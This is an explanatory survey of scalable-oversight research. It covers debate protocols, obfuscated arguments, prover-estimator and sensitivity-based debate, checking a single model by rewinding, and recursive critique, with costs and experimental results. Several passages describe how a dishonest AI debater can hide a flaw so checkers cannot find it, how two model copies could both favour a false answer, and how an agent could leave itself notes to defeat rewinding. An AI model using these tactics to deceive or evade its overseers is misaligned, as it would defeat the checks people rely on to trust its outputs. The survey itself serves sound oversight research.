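Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested extra rounds of debate in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). For each of 28 questions, the team sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. They then selected the solutions that a weaker judge favoured, as a low-compute substitute for training. Adding a critique generally made the selected solutions more accurate. Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy further on programming problems and visual puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs. For comparison, the team also gave the solver as many extra thinking tokens as the longest debate had used. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, so its benefit there did not come only from using more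 tokens. On formal proofs, the extra thinking helped more than debate did.

More rounds can also make the participants more alike. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) studies debate without a judge, in which several models discuss a problem and then vote. Accuracy tends to rise in the first rounds and can later fall, as the models read increasingly similar material and their errors become more correlated.

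None of these experiments tested recursive depth. Their debaters kept arguing about the same solution, whereas in the prime-counting example each round halves the claim in dispute. Free-form debate, the subject of *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026), does not force the argument to narrow in this way. In the training study, the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, not whether one step followed from the previous ones. If Bob exposed a flaw in the reasoning, the judge might still have to solve the problem to find out whether the answer was right. Kenton and colleagues note that this removes part of the advantage debate has in theory.

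Nobody has yet shown that a language model or a person can judge a million-step argument by checking one step. Arcadia Alignment hopes to study debates that split a problem into simpler claims, but its method samples many branches at every level, so the number of model calls grows exponentially with depth. Three levels took about 52,500 calls and $500 per question. At the same price per call, a fourth level with 20 replies to each rebuttal would raise the cost to about $10,000.

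## Debate: how hard the debaters must search

Cross-examination lets a judge settle a million-step argument by reading 23 bits, but only if the opponent can name a faulty step. Finding a flaw may take a real debater far more work than hiding one.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics problems with human debaters and judges. They chose judges who passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong. Better rules fixed many early failures. For example, dishonest debaters used ambiguous words and later picked whichever meaning suited them, so the team let debaters question each other about earlier statements. But under every version of the rules, a dishonest debater could still build a long argument with a fatal error in it, without either side knowing where the error was. Barnes and Christiano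 call this an obfuscated argument.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has found. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She picks a number X and says that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. A quick test shows both debaters that her conclusion is wrong, so at least one of these claims must be false. But Bob can only guess which, because he doesn't know even roughly where the factors lie, and following the argument to its end would mean finding them. In the earlier prime-counting example, by contrast, he could count the primes in each half himself.

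A similar method works for other questions. Alice picks a supporting claim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She argues that the claim is true and that it implies her answer, then defends both statements in the same way. In a version from formal logic, each level doubles the number of claims, and exactly one of them is false. If Bob chooses at random, his chance of reaching the false claim is one in 1,024 after ten levels and about one in a million after 20.

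Bob's only honest reply is that there must be a flaw somewhere, but a dishonest Bob can say the same about a sound argument. Honest arguments about the physics problems were also long and fragile. Two of them had about 30 claims each when less than half of the argument had been written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could use this tactic on every physics question they studied. They gave worked examples but no success rate, and they had not systematically shown the arguments to other experts, so it is unclear how often other experts would spot the flaw. Iterated amplification has the same weakness. If someone splits a question into sub-questions that the model can't answer, the resulting tree may look just like a good one until somebody expands all of it.

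Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws. The argument must be either fairly short or robust enough to stay correct unless many of its steps are wrong. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate still needs.

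### Writing out every step

One solution is to make Alice write out her whole argument before Bob responds. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that this makes debate *doubly efficient*, meaning that the judge does very little work and an honest debater needs only slightly more computing than the task itself, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

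Suppose checking an answer takes T steps, some of which call for human judgment. Alice writes out all T steps, and the debate proceeds by cross-examination. Each honest debater does work on the order of T log T, while the number of human judgments doesn't grow with T. Bob can go through the steps in order until he reaches a wrong one, so he doesn't have to guess.

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the paper also covers human judgments that vary at random. In one example, a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice has to leave out studies with clear flaws. When she rejects a study, she also estimates what share of people would call it flawed, say three quarters. If Bob objects, the judge polls human raters, and Alice wins if the result is close enough to her estimate.

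The number of human judgments needed depends on how much small errors in them affect the final answer. Suppose that shifting the probability of every human answer by up to ε can shift the probability of the final answer by up to Kε. The judge then needs on the order of K² human judgments. If K stays constant as T grows, that number stays constant too. In the worst case, K is about as large as T, and the debate saves no human effort. Even in the best case, with K = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million human judgments to settle one disputed step. The proof is about growth rates, and a more careful design could probably use far fewer.

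After training, the debate must still run each time the model answers a question, but without human judges. People trust Alice's answer if Bob finds nothing wrong with it. Irving and colleagues had instead hoped that a trained system could answer without a debate.

### Putting probabilities on claims

Having to write everything down is a serious restriction. For a large change to a program, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, go back to arguments that unfold one branch at a time, and change Bob's job:

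1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states how likely he thinks each answer is.
2. Alice splits the claim into q sub-claims, and Bob gives probabilities for them.
3. Alice picks the sub-claim where she thinks Bob is furthest from the truth, and says whether his probability is too high or too low.
4. That sub-claim becomes the new claim. After d rounds, a person judges the last one.

Alice earns points by correctly predicting the direction of Bob's errors. In each round, the protocol compares Bob's earlier probability for a claim with the probability implied by his new estimates for its parts. In the last round, it compares his probability with the human verdict. The points at stake grow every round, so when Bob finally has to abandon a false estimate, an honest Alice wins back more than she lost.

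Bob therefore no longer has to find the flaw. Suppose Alice hides one false claim among ten, and neither of them knows which it is. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks, he is probably off by only a tenth, and if she hides the flaw among ten more claims, he will probably be off by a hundredth. She earns almost nothing, because she can't point to the flaw either. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare this to reviewing a program that puts all its logic into one giant function. Such a program is probably full of bugs, but even the person who wrote it doesn't know where they are.

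A commenter asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob didn't. Irving replied that the guarantee requires Bob to know what Alice knows, which is plausible if both are copies of the same model.

The protocol can also reject sound arguments. Bob can undermine a fragile argument by lowering many probabilities slightly, so an honest Alice needs a *stable* one. An argument is stable if the main answer is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε. Here ρ is similar to the product b·s in the simple error model, but it is defined for the most damaging possible pattern of errors instead of independent ones. Alice must also know the right answer to every sub-claim.

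Bob's probabilities take a lot of computing. One debate needs on the order of

q·2^(3q)·n·d³/η²

calls to the debaters' model, where n is the length of the question and η is how far the points may stray from their ideal values. The factor 2^(3q) arises because Bob has to spread his probabilities over every combination of true and false sub-claims. It is 32,768 for five sub-claims and about a billion for ten. To reward honesty reliably, η must be smaller than 1/ρ^(d+1). With ρ = 4 and d = 5, that adds a factor of at least 17 million.

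The proof shows only that suitable probabilities exist with this much computation. It constructs them using the true answers, so nobody could run the construction, and training would have to find the probabilities some other way. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three researchers who later joined the project found and fixed the error.

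Barnes admired the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. A judge could always stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part is staying safe without also rejecting honest arguments that look the same. She said the protocol doesn't solve the examples from 2020. Irving agreed with her assessment.

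### Sampling the claims that carry the weight

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) show in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that Bob only has to understand how the main claim depends on the sub-claims. He doesn't have to find the flaw or estimate probabilities.

Suppose Alice wants to justify an assumption in a statistical study, and everyone agrees to accept it if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If fewer than 50 actually do, at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob can then pick one of the 66 at random, without having read any of the papers, and have at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about one in four, of picking a false claim.

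If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support her, being wrong about one of them is enough to lose her the majority. Bob's chance of picking that paper may be as low as one in 50, and he would have to check all 50 to be certain of finding it.

*Fractional block sensitivity* (ρ) measures this difference. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight of zero or more, such that any set of sub-claims whose reversal would change the main answer has a total weight of at least 1. ρ is the smallest total weight, summed over all sub-claims, that meets this condition. In the first case, Bob gives each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17. Overturning the majority means reversing at least 17 of them, so any set that does so weighs at least 1, and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. With a majority of exactly two thirds of a very large number of papers, ρ would be 4, the figure that Li and colleagues use. In the second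 case, each of the 50 papers needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50.

Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining sub-answers and on a limit for ρ. Each layer then works as follows:

1. Alice splits the claim into q sub-claims and says which are true. She loses at once if her answers don't imply what she said about the claim.
2. Bob calculates ρ for her answers. She loses at once if it is over the limit.
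3. Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and it becomes the next claim.

After d layers, a person judges the last claim, and Alice loses if the person disagrees with her. A limit of 4 on ρ allows an argument from 66 of 99 papers but not from 65, because ρ is then 65/16, just over 4.

### The chance of catching a lie

Suppose that Alice has given a false answer to the current claim. Correct sub-answers would have led to the correct answer, so correcting her false sub-answers must change the result. By the definition of the weights, her false sub-answers therefore weigh at least 1 in total. All the weights together come to at most ρ, so Bob picks a false sub-answer with probability at least 1/ρ. Alice then has to defend a false claim one layer down, and the same reasoning applies again. The chance that she loses is at least

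ρ^(−d).

If the debate runs R times, the chance that a lie escapes every time is at most

(1 − ρ^(−d))^R ≤ e^(−R/ρ^d).

If R = c·ρ^d·ln n, the chance of missing a lie is at most n^(−c). The debate therefore has to run O(ρ^d log n) times for that chance to become very small as the questions grow.

With ρ = 4 and five layers, a single run has at least a 1 in 4^5 (1,024) chance of catching a lie, so about 4,700 runs are enough to catch it with 99% probability. Visiting the whole tree would mean checking 99^5 leaves, or about 9.5 billion. The runs can be done in parallel, so waiting time grows only with d.

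The table shows how much the cost depends on Alice's margin when every layer has 99 sub-claims.

| Sub-claims Alice says are true | Fewest that must be false if she is lying | ρ | ρ^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 30 |
| 75 | 26 | 2.9 | 200 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 880 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 65,000 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 312 million |

Each run ends with a human verdict, and 4,700 verdicts is a lot for one question. If Bob can predict people's verdicts, he could do most of the runs privately and bring the judge only a claim he expects a person to reject.

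The theorems assume that human judgment is always right. If people misjudged 1% of claims at random, an honest Alice would lose about 47 of the 4,700 runs, even though losing a single run is supposed to prove that she lied. Asking several more people about those 47 claims would correct most of the mistakes with little extra work. But if people consistently misjudge some claim, an honest Alice loses whenever Bob reaches it.

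This protocol has three advantages over prover-estimator debate. Its guarantee holds for every individual question, honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, and it handles many sub-claims better. With 99 sub-claims, the work required by prover-estimator debate includes a factor of 2^(3q) that exceeds 10^89, whereas here Alice answers 99 sub-claims per layer. Bob could take a long time to calculate the weights if the rule for combining answers is complicated, but for a majority vote they follow from symmetry.

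### What the bound means for depth

Each added layer multiplies the number of runs by ρ, so the cost is exponential in depth. But depth usually grows slowly with the size of the problem. A tree with N leaves and q sub-claims per step has log N/log q layers, which gives

ρ^d = N^(log ρ/log q).

With ρ = 4 and q = 99, the exponent is about 0.3, so an argument with a thousand times as many leaves needs only about eight times as many runs. But if ρ is as large as q, the exponent is 1, and sampling saves nothing over checking every leaf. More generally, if d grows in proportion to log n, ρ^d grows as a fixed power of n.

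Wide, shallow arguments need fewer runs than narrow, deep ones. Suppose Alice splits each claim into nine parts and says that six are true. If she is lying, at least two of the six must be false, so the sensitivity ρ is 3. Ten such layers have about 3.5 billion leaves, which is fewer than five layers of 99 have. But the ten layers need about 59,000 runs and the five need only about 1,000, because the slightly lower sensitivity doesn't make up for the five extra layers.

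Errors can't level off here as they could in the simple error model, because ρ is at least 1 whenever the sub-answers can affect the result. A liar chooses where to put the errors, so they never die out as they pass up through the levels of sub-answers.

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol of this kind can do much better. If every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker that reaches the right verdict with probability 1 − ε needs at least

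(1 − 2ε)·ρ^d

human judgments. For ρ = 4, five layers and 99% reliability, that is 1,004.

The proof shows that a liar can put the false claims where the checker is least likely to look, whatever plan the checker has for choosing leaves. Among the 66 papers, Alice chooses the 17 that get the least attention, which together receive at most 17/66 of it. She does the same among the sub-claims of each of those 17, and so on down. After d layers, the false leaves receive at most (17/66)^d of the checker's attention. Until the checker reaches one of them, everything looks as it would if Alice were honest.

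This bound counts the judgments of Bob and the judge together, including any that Bob predicts for himself. It is therefore consistent with doubly-efficient debate, where the judge checks one step but Bob may have to go through every step.

The lower bound also requires a different question at every leaf, and it treats human judgment as a black box, which the debaters can learn about only one answer at a time. Classical interactive proofs do better by using the inner structure of the computation they check. Doing the same with human judgment would mean something like reading the code that produces it, which Li and colleagues think implausible. Less drastic assumptions might still help; *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives a way to check computations with a single debater if, for example, the judgments have a simple algebraic structure.

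The bound ρ^(−d) describes the case where Alice has hidden the flaw perfectly. In practice, Bob often has some idea of where her argument is weak, and he can then do better than the bound.

### Which arguments are robust enough

An argument has low sensitivity if it rests on plenty of evidence and no single piece is essential. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, they are still the majority even if up to a sixth of all the studies turn out to be worthless. Similarly, a programmer can defend a piece of code with enough passing tests that the code probably works even if a few of the tests prove little.

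A mathematical proof is at the other extreme, because it fails if any step fails. When all q sub-claims must be true, ρ = q. If Alice halves a proof of about a million steps 20 times, then ρ = 2 and ρ^d = 2^20, so Bob needs about a million runs to find a single bad step. Contracts can be just as fragile. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras mention companies and governments that lost millions because of misplaced commas. The claim that a program contains no back door has the same form, since a back door in any part makes it false. An overseer would particularly like to settle such claims, but sampling helps least with them, so either Bob must know where to look or Alice must write everything out.

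Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checkable proofs for mathematical sub-claims and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. They don't know whether most important questions divide cleanly into these two kinds of claim.

It is also unclear how often honest debaters could find a robust argument if they tried. Barnes thinks that the debaters in her experiments might have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence. But extra evidence makes an argument longer. Jacob Pfau, another researcher in the discussion, proposed testing this with questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters would see the proof, so they would have to argue from what makes a proof natural. Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence would look like for such questions.

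Brown-Cohen and Irving report that robust arguments exist whenever there is enough independent evidence, using a construction similar to von Neumann's majority voting. Someone still has to decide whether the evidence is independent. Suppose all 66 papers use the same faulty data. If people can recognise the fault, Bob's job is easy because every paper is bad. If they can't, the human judge will accept any paper he picks, and the debate will confirm a false claim. A low ρ makes lies easier to catch, but it doesn't protect against errors in the evidence that the judge can't recognise.

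### Training the debaters

A low chance of catching lies is a bigger problem during training. If each training question gets one debate, a lying Alice loses only about once in ρ^d debates, so she may need that many before she gets any useful signal. This is still far fewer than in the original recursive debate, where a Bob who can't find the flaw may need q^d debates.

Prover-estimator debate requires extra training for Bob because its guarantee assumes that he has adapted to Alice's current strategy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob follows a fixed calculation, so he should need much less training.

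Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, report the first attempt to train language models with prover-estimator debate. They used questions about long passages of text, with small Llama models as both debaters and larger models in place of the human judge. The debaters barely learned. With a model of one billion parameters, Bob's accuracy stayed around 60% and Alice's average reward was mostly negative. Models of three and eight billion parameters also showed no clear improvement. Training the largest for 120 rounds took four days and 200 gigabytes of graphics memory.

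Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models can learn from this kind of training, but their evidence doesn't rule out simpler explanations. In a sample debate, Alice's sub-claims drifted from the claims they were meant to support, and Bob's probabilities stayed close to 50% although he could see the passage. Alice received one update every five rounds, for at most 100 rounds, so the smallest model had only about 20 updates to learn her role. The team also trained Bob directly on the judge models' labels, whereas the protocol rewards him for limiting Alice's points. The debates were shallow and none tested obfuscated arguments, so the study provides little evidence on whether more capable models could use the protocol.

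Debaters also have to learn what the judge will accept, which most of the theory leaves out. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) model debaters who start without knowing the judge's standards and see only one verdict per debate. They construct cases in which opposing debaters never learn to give the right answers, while debaters who cooperate to find out what the judge wants make only a fixed number of mistakes.

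Lechner and colleagues prove that debate can be much more sensitive to wrong verdicts during training than ordinary online learning is to wrong labels. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct label after each attempt, k wrong labels lead to roughly k additional mistakes, plus smaller terms. In the worst cases for debate, debaters who would make at most ten mistakes with a perfect judge make on the order of ten mistakes for every wrong verdict.

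## Proofs that rewind the model being checked

The debate protocols in the last two sections rely on one debater arguing for the right answer. Developers need oversight because they don't know which models to trust, so this is a large assumption. If two copies of a model both preferred a false answer, Bob would never name the faulty step. Some protocols therefore question a single model and assume nothing about its honesty.

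### What an honest opponent is worth

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer who pays two companies to run the same training job and gets two different results. Each company saves its progress at, say, 20 points. The customer finds the first point where the two records differ, and the companies re-run the stretch before it with closer save points. They repeat this until the dispute is narrowed to one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, which the customer can redo. The re-running adds under 6% to the training. If one company is honest, the customer gets its result.

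The whole scheme costs less than ten times as much as the job, while a cryptographic proof that a single company did the job properly costs at least 10,000 times as much as the job. But if both companies in the scheme lie, the customer may accept a false result.

An honest opponent can be worth even more when facts are expensive to check. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) studies how to choose the more accurate of two models. The models might predict how proteins interact, for example, where finding each true answer takes a laboratory experiment. With two competing advisers, one of them honest, the researcher needs only one experiment, even if the models are almost equally accurate. With a single adviser, the same precision would take an experiment for almost every possible input.

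### Halving with a single model

The simplest way to check a long computation with one model resembles the prime-counting debate, except that nobody knows which half to pick. Rothblum (2026), in *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Arguments for Bounded-Space from One-Way Functions*, describes it for a computation of T steps:

1. The model states the result, and the full state of the computation halfway through.
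2. The checker picks the first or second half at random.
3. The model states the midpoint of that half, the checker picks again, and so on until one step remains. The checker carries out that step itself.

For 2^20 steps, the checker reads 20 midpoints and does one step of work, and the model does little more than run the computation. But if the result is false, a lying model can choose its midpoints so that only one half is ever false. The checker has a 50% chance of picking the true half, and if it does, the model can answer every later question truthfully. The checker catches the lie only if it picks the false half 20 times in a row. The probability of this is 1/T for T steps, or about one in a million here. Catching the lie with 99% probability would take about 4.8 million runs, far more work than running the computation. In a debate, Bob also runs the computation, so he can see which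 half is false.

Later protocols fix this by checking many claims together. *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) has the model commit to many intermediate states at once by sending checksums, which are short summaries that bind it to particular values. Because there may be only one false claim about these states, the protocol first runs tests that turn one false claim into many. A small random sample of the claims would then include a false one. The checker's time is some fixed power of 2^√(log T) and of the memory the computation uses. For a million steps, 2^√(log T) is only about 22, though the power may be large. In Rothblum's own protocol, the checker's time grows only as a power of log T, but the protocol assumes that the model can't break a standard kind of cryptography.

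These repairs use the mathematical structure of each step, so they don't work when a step is a person's judgment. *How to Avoid Debate* cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no efficient single-model protocol can handle every computation that queries a black box, such as a human judge. If the result depends on a million judgments all being right, the checker has to check every one.

### Results that survive some wrong answers

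*Robustness* rules out this bad case. A computation is ε-robust on a given input if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the black box's answers are wrong. Suppose a computation asks 1,000 questions and reports whether more than half the answers are yes. If 700 are yes, it would take 200 wrong answers to change the result, so the computation tolerates 199 and ε is 0.199. Robustness is related to the sensitivity described in the previous section, but it counts wrong answers across the whole computation instead of at each split.

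*How to Avoid Debate* argues that the assumption is natural for human judgment, because people make mistakes anyway and a result that depends on every answer being right doesn't mean much. It also suggests adding robustness by rephrasing questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

Simple repetition doesn't achieve this. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if all of its 1,000 clauses are, so one wrong answer in 1,000 changes the result. If 101 people judge each clause and the majority decides, 51 wrong answers about a single clause still change the result, and those are only about one in 2,000 of the 101,000 answers. The extra votes protect against random mistakes, but not against a liar who can make all the wrong answers about the same clause.

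Robustness also tends to fall with depth. In the five-layer tree of the previous section, a liar can overturn a claim by falsifying 17 of its 66 true sub-claims. The liar can therefore overturn the top claim by falsifying only 17^5, or 1.4 million, of the 9.5 billion judgments at the bottom. That puts ε at about one in 6,700, and each further layer would divide it by almost six.

### Asking again from a saved state

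For a robust computation, the checker would ideally look at a few random entries in the model's record of its work. But a dishonest model may have no fixed record. If the checker asks for entry 5 and then entry 900, the model can make up entry 900 to fit its answer for entry 5. Sending the whole record would prevent this, but the record could be millions of entries long.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) relies on developers being able to save an AI model's state and restore it later. The checker saves the state, asks for one entry, restores the state and asks for another. The model has no memory of the first question, so the second answer can't depend on it.

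The protocol works as follows:

1. The model runs the computation and records every step, including each question to the black box and its answer. It stores the record in an error-correcting code, which makes any two different records differ in many places.
2. The checker reads a few entries, restoring the model before each one. It tests whether the recorded steps lead to the claimed result, taking the black box's recorded answers for granted.
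3. The checker picks about 1.8/ε of the recorded questions at random, puts them to the black box itself, and compares the answers.
4. It accepts the result only if every test succeeds.

In the halving protocol, one false step could go unnoticed among a million true ones. The code addresses this by spreading the effect of a false step across so many entries that a few random reads are likely to detect it.

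The third step relies on robustness. If the recorded steps are consistent but the result is false, more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers must be wrong. The chance that t random checks miss all of them is at most

(1 − ε)^t ≤ e^(−εt).

With t = (ln 6)/ε, or about 1.8/ε, this is at most one in six. The other tests can fail too, which brings the total chance of accepting a false result to at most one in three. For ε = 0.2, one run needs nine questions to the black box. Five runs need 45 and reduce the risk to at most one in 243.

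### What each protocol costs

The number of questions grows as 1/ε, however long the computation is. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the computation's size. The model's work grows in proportion to that size, and the checker's work grows roughly with the length of the input and output plus 1/ε. Before the first run, the checker must also read a description of the computation, which takes time roughly proportional to its size, but it can reuse this preparation for every later input.

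*How to Avoid Debate* introduced this use of robustness and gave two earlier protocols for it. In the first, the model sends checksums of its record. If some questions depend on the answers to earlier ones, each level of dependence needs a further proof. In the second, the model sends a hash (a short fingerprint) of the whole record, which is safe only if the model can't find two records with the same hash.

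The table compares the resources needed for a yes-or-no result, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Here n is the input's length, ℓ is the number of questions in the whole computation, d is the number of levels of questions that depend on one another, and D is the depth of the circuit.

| How the checker ties the model to its record | Questions to the black box | Rounds | Checker's computing |
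|---|---|---|---|
| Checksums | d/ε | d·D | d·(εℓD + 1/ε + n) |
| Hashing | 1/ε | constant | 1/ε + n |
| Rewinding | 1/ε | logarithmic | 1/ε + n |

With checksums and a fixed ε, the checker's computing grows with ℓ, so the protocol reduces human judgments but not machine time. Hashing takes about as little computing for the checker as rewinding does, but it relies on cryptography. Guan and colleagues are wary of this reliance because cryptography rests on unproven assumptions, which AI systems are increasingly scrutinizing. They cite recent AI-discovered results that, if correct, refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain problems are, and allow a faster attack on one widely used kind of encryption.

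Rewinding can also reduce the model's work. When Guan and colleagues replaced hashing with rewinding in Flock, a leading proof system for ordinary computations, the program producing the proofs ran 1.8 to 2.1 times faster. Part of the gain came from a lower security setting, which is enough because a cheating model gets one attempt with the checker instead of unlimited attempts in private.

Under all of these formulas, deeper trees still need more human judgments, because ε shrinks as layers are added. For the five-layer tree with ε at one in 6,700, finding a wrong answer with 99% probability takes about 31,000 human judgments. The debate protocol of Li and colleagues needed about 4,700, because Bob samples only the sub-claims that Alice says are true. Doing without an honest opponent therefore takes between six and seven times as many judgments in this example.

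### When checking beats doing the work

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol with the judge from the 2018 debate experiment, which guesses a handwritten digit from a few of its pixels. The computation ran this judge on many random six-pixel views of one image and checked whether most of its guesses matched a proposed digit. The team ran it on 50 images, with between 256 (2^8) and about 67 million (2^26) views of each.

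The checker asked the judge about 76 questions at every size. This number hardly changed because the computations were all about equally robust, with a median ε of 0.30 to 0.32. At that level, 76 questions are enough to make the chance of accepting a false result less than one in a trillion. At the largest size, the checker asked 840,000 times fewer questions than the full computation required.

The savings in time were much smaller, as the table shows.

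| Views | Time to run the computation directly | Checker's time, as a multiple | Model's time, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^8 | 0.06 microseconds | 6,976 | 4,809 |
| 2^16 | 15 microseconds | 46 | 117 |
| 2^20 | 0.24 milliseconds | 4.0 | 65 |
| 2^22 | 0.95 milliseconds | 1.2 | 61 |
| 2^24 | 3.8 milliseconds | 0.39 | 59 |
| 2^26 | 15.5 milliseconds | 0.12 | 59 |

The checker became faster than direct evaluation only above about seven million views. This is the protocol's *break-even size*. Suppose each question to the judge costs c, and the checker's other work costs F. Asking all q questions costs cq, while checking costs 76c + F, so checking is cheaper when

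q > 76 + F/c.

The break-even size was so large because c was only about 0.23 billionths of a second, while F was more than a thousandth of a second. The team had computed the judge's answers in advance, so each question was just a table look-up. If a question took a millionth of a second, the break-even size would be around 600. If it took a second, as a call to a large model might, or a minute of a person's time, the size would be 77. The count of 76 questions is therefore a better guide to human oversight than the figure of seven million.

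But the experiment doesn't show that the protocol beats a simple poll. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that for a majority vote over a fixed set of views, the checker could sample about as many views itself and estimate the result without consulting the model. The protocol is useful when the computation does something more complicated with the answers or uses them to choose later questions. The experiment didn't include such a case.

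The team also picked images for which the 256-view computation was right and had an ε of at least one in eight. No one yet knows how many realistic oversight tasks are robust enough. The fragile proofs and contracts in the previous section are not robust enough, because their ε is so small that the checker would have to repeat nearly every judgment.

### Memory, mistakes and missing instructions

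The guarantee fails if the model can store information somewhere that the checker doesn't rewind. When a language model's only memory is its conversation, rewinding is easy, because the developer can send the same conversation again with a different last question. An agent that can write files or send messages could leave itself a note about what the checker has asked. Guan and colleagues also don't count the work of saving and restoring the model, although restoring a real model requires copying its state, and the protocol does this before every question. Their experiments used an ordinary program in place of the model.

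The model also has to answer every question in the computation, not just the ones the checker samples. If the black box is human judgment, the model must predict millions of human answers accurately. The protocol treats those answers as fixed, but people are inconsistent. If a person's answer differed at random from the model's correct prediction 1% of the time, an honest model would fail at least one of 76 checks more than half the time. The checker could allow a few mismatches, but the published proof doesn't cover this. A false result with ε at 0.31 would still stand out, because it would produce about 24 mismatches on average. Like debate, the protocol can't correct mistakes that people make consistently.

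Finally, somebody has to specify the computation in advance. The checker may be too weak to run it, but must know which questions to ask and how to combine the answers. Wentworth raised the same difficulty about splitting questions. One open problem listed in *How to Avoid Debate* is how to check work that nobody can write down a procedure for.

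## Critiques of critiques in exams and proof checking

In recursive critique, one person or model judges an answer, another judges that judgment, and so on. Unlike rewinding, it needs no procedure written down in advance. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested it with people and with language models in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*.

Checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Wen and colleagues argue that writing a critique is also a kind of problem-solving, so checking a critique should be easier than writing one. Someone who reviews a critique of a long proof can see which steps are in dispute, instead of having to find the proof's weak points themselves. Wen and colleagues also suppose that the same holds at every further level of critique. If so, a person who can't judge an AI system's answer might still be able to judge a critique of a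 critique of it, much as a manager evaluates a subordinate's assessment without going through every detail.

### Three, five and seven units of work

Everyone in the protocol answers the original question, whatever their level:

1. Two people answer the question separately and explain their reasoning.
2. A critic reads both answers, assesses them, and gives an answer of their own. This is one level of critique.
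3. For two levels, two critics do this separately. A new judge then reads both answers and both critiques before answering.
4. For three levels, two such judges work separately, and a final judge reads all six earlier pieces.

Wen and colleagues count each piece of writing as one unit of effort. One level takes about 3 units, two levels take 5, and three take 7, so n levels take 2n + 1.

The effort grows linearly because both critics read the same two answers. If each critic needed a fresh pair, the work would form a tree and take 3, 7 and 15 units for one, two and three levels. At ten levels, the shared version takes 21 units and the tree takes 2,047. But with shared answers, a mistake common to both reaches every judge above them.

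Waiting time also grows linearly, because the two people at each level can work at the same time. Reading grows faster. A judge at level n has 2n earlier pieces to read, and the whole process takes 2n² readings (2, 8 and 18 for the first three levels), so the effort count is fair only if the pieces are short.

### People judging people

Wen and colleagues recruited 32 people with bachelor's degrees, most of them experienced data labellers. The questions came from Chinese exams in English, mathematics, Chinese, visual puzzles and civil-service reasoning. Each exam supplied 64 multiple-choice questions, and participants had up to 20 minutes per question at each level. Only the English and mathematics tests went up to three levels.

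The table gives the results for school mathematics. The vote column shows the result of a majority vote at each level, using the same total effort as one third-level judgment.

| Level | Accuracy of one person | Majority vote with 7 units of effort | Minutes per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 66.29% | 85.94% (seven answers) | 14.6 |
| Critique | 82.50% | 88.28% (five critiques) | 14.6 |
| Critique of critiques | 90.62% | 91.15% (three judgments) | 15.5 |
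| Third level | 93.75% | 93.75% (one judgment) | 14.1 |

Accuracy rose by 27 percentage points from the first answer to the third level, but each third-level judgment took about 103 minutes of work in total. Seven people could have answered the question and voted in about the same time, and the third level would have been 8 points more accurate than their vote. It was 2.6 points more accurate than a vote among three second-level judges, a difference of fewer than two questions out of 64.

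The pattern was similar in English, where accuracy rose from 49.11% to 67.19%. A vote among seven answers scored 57.03%, and a vote among five critiques scored 63.28%.

All five exams had at least two levels. At equal effort, a second-level judge scored 4.5 points more on average than a vote among five answers, but only 1.6 points more than a vote among three critiques, a difference of about one question in 64. Most of the benefit of critique therefore came from the first level.

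The judges did more than count opinions. In mathematics, they scored 90.62% at the second level and 93.75% at the third, while a simple majority of the earlier pieces would have scored 81.25% and 87.50%.

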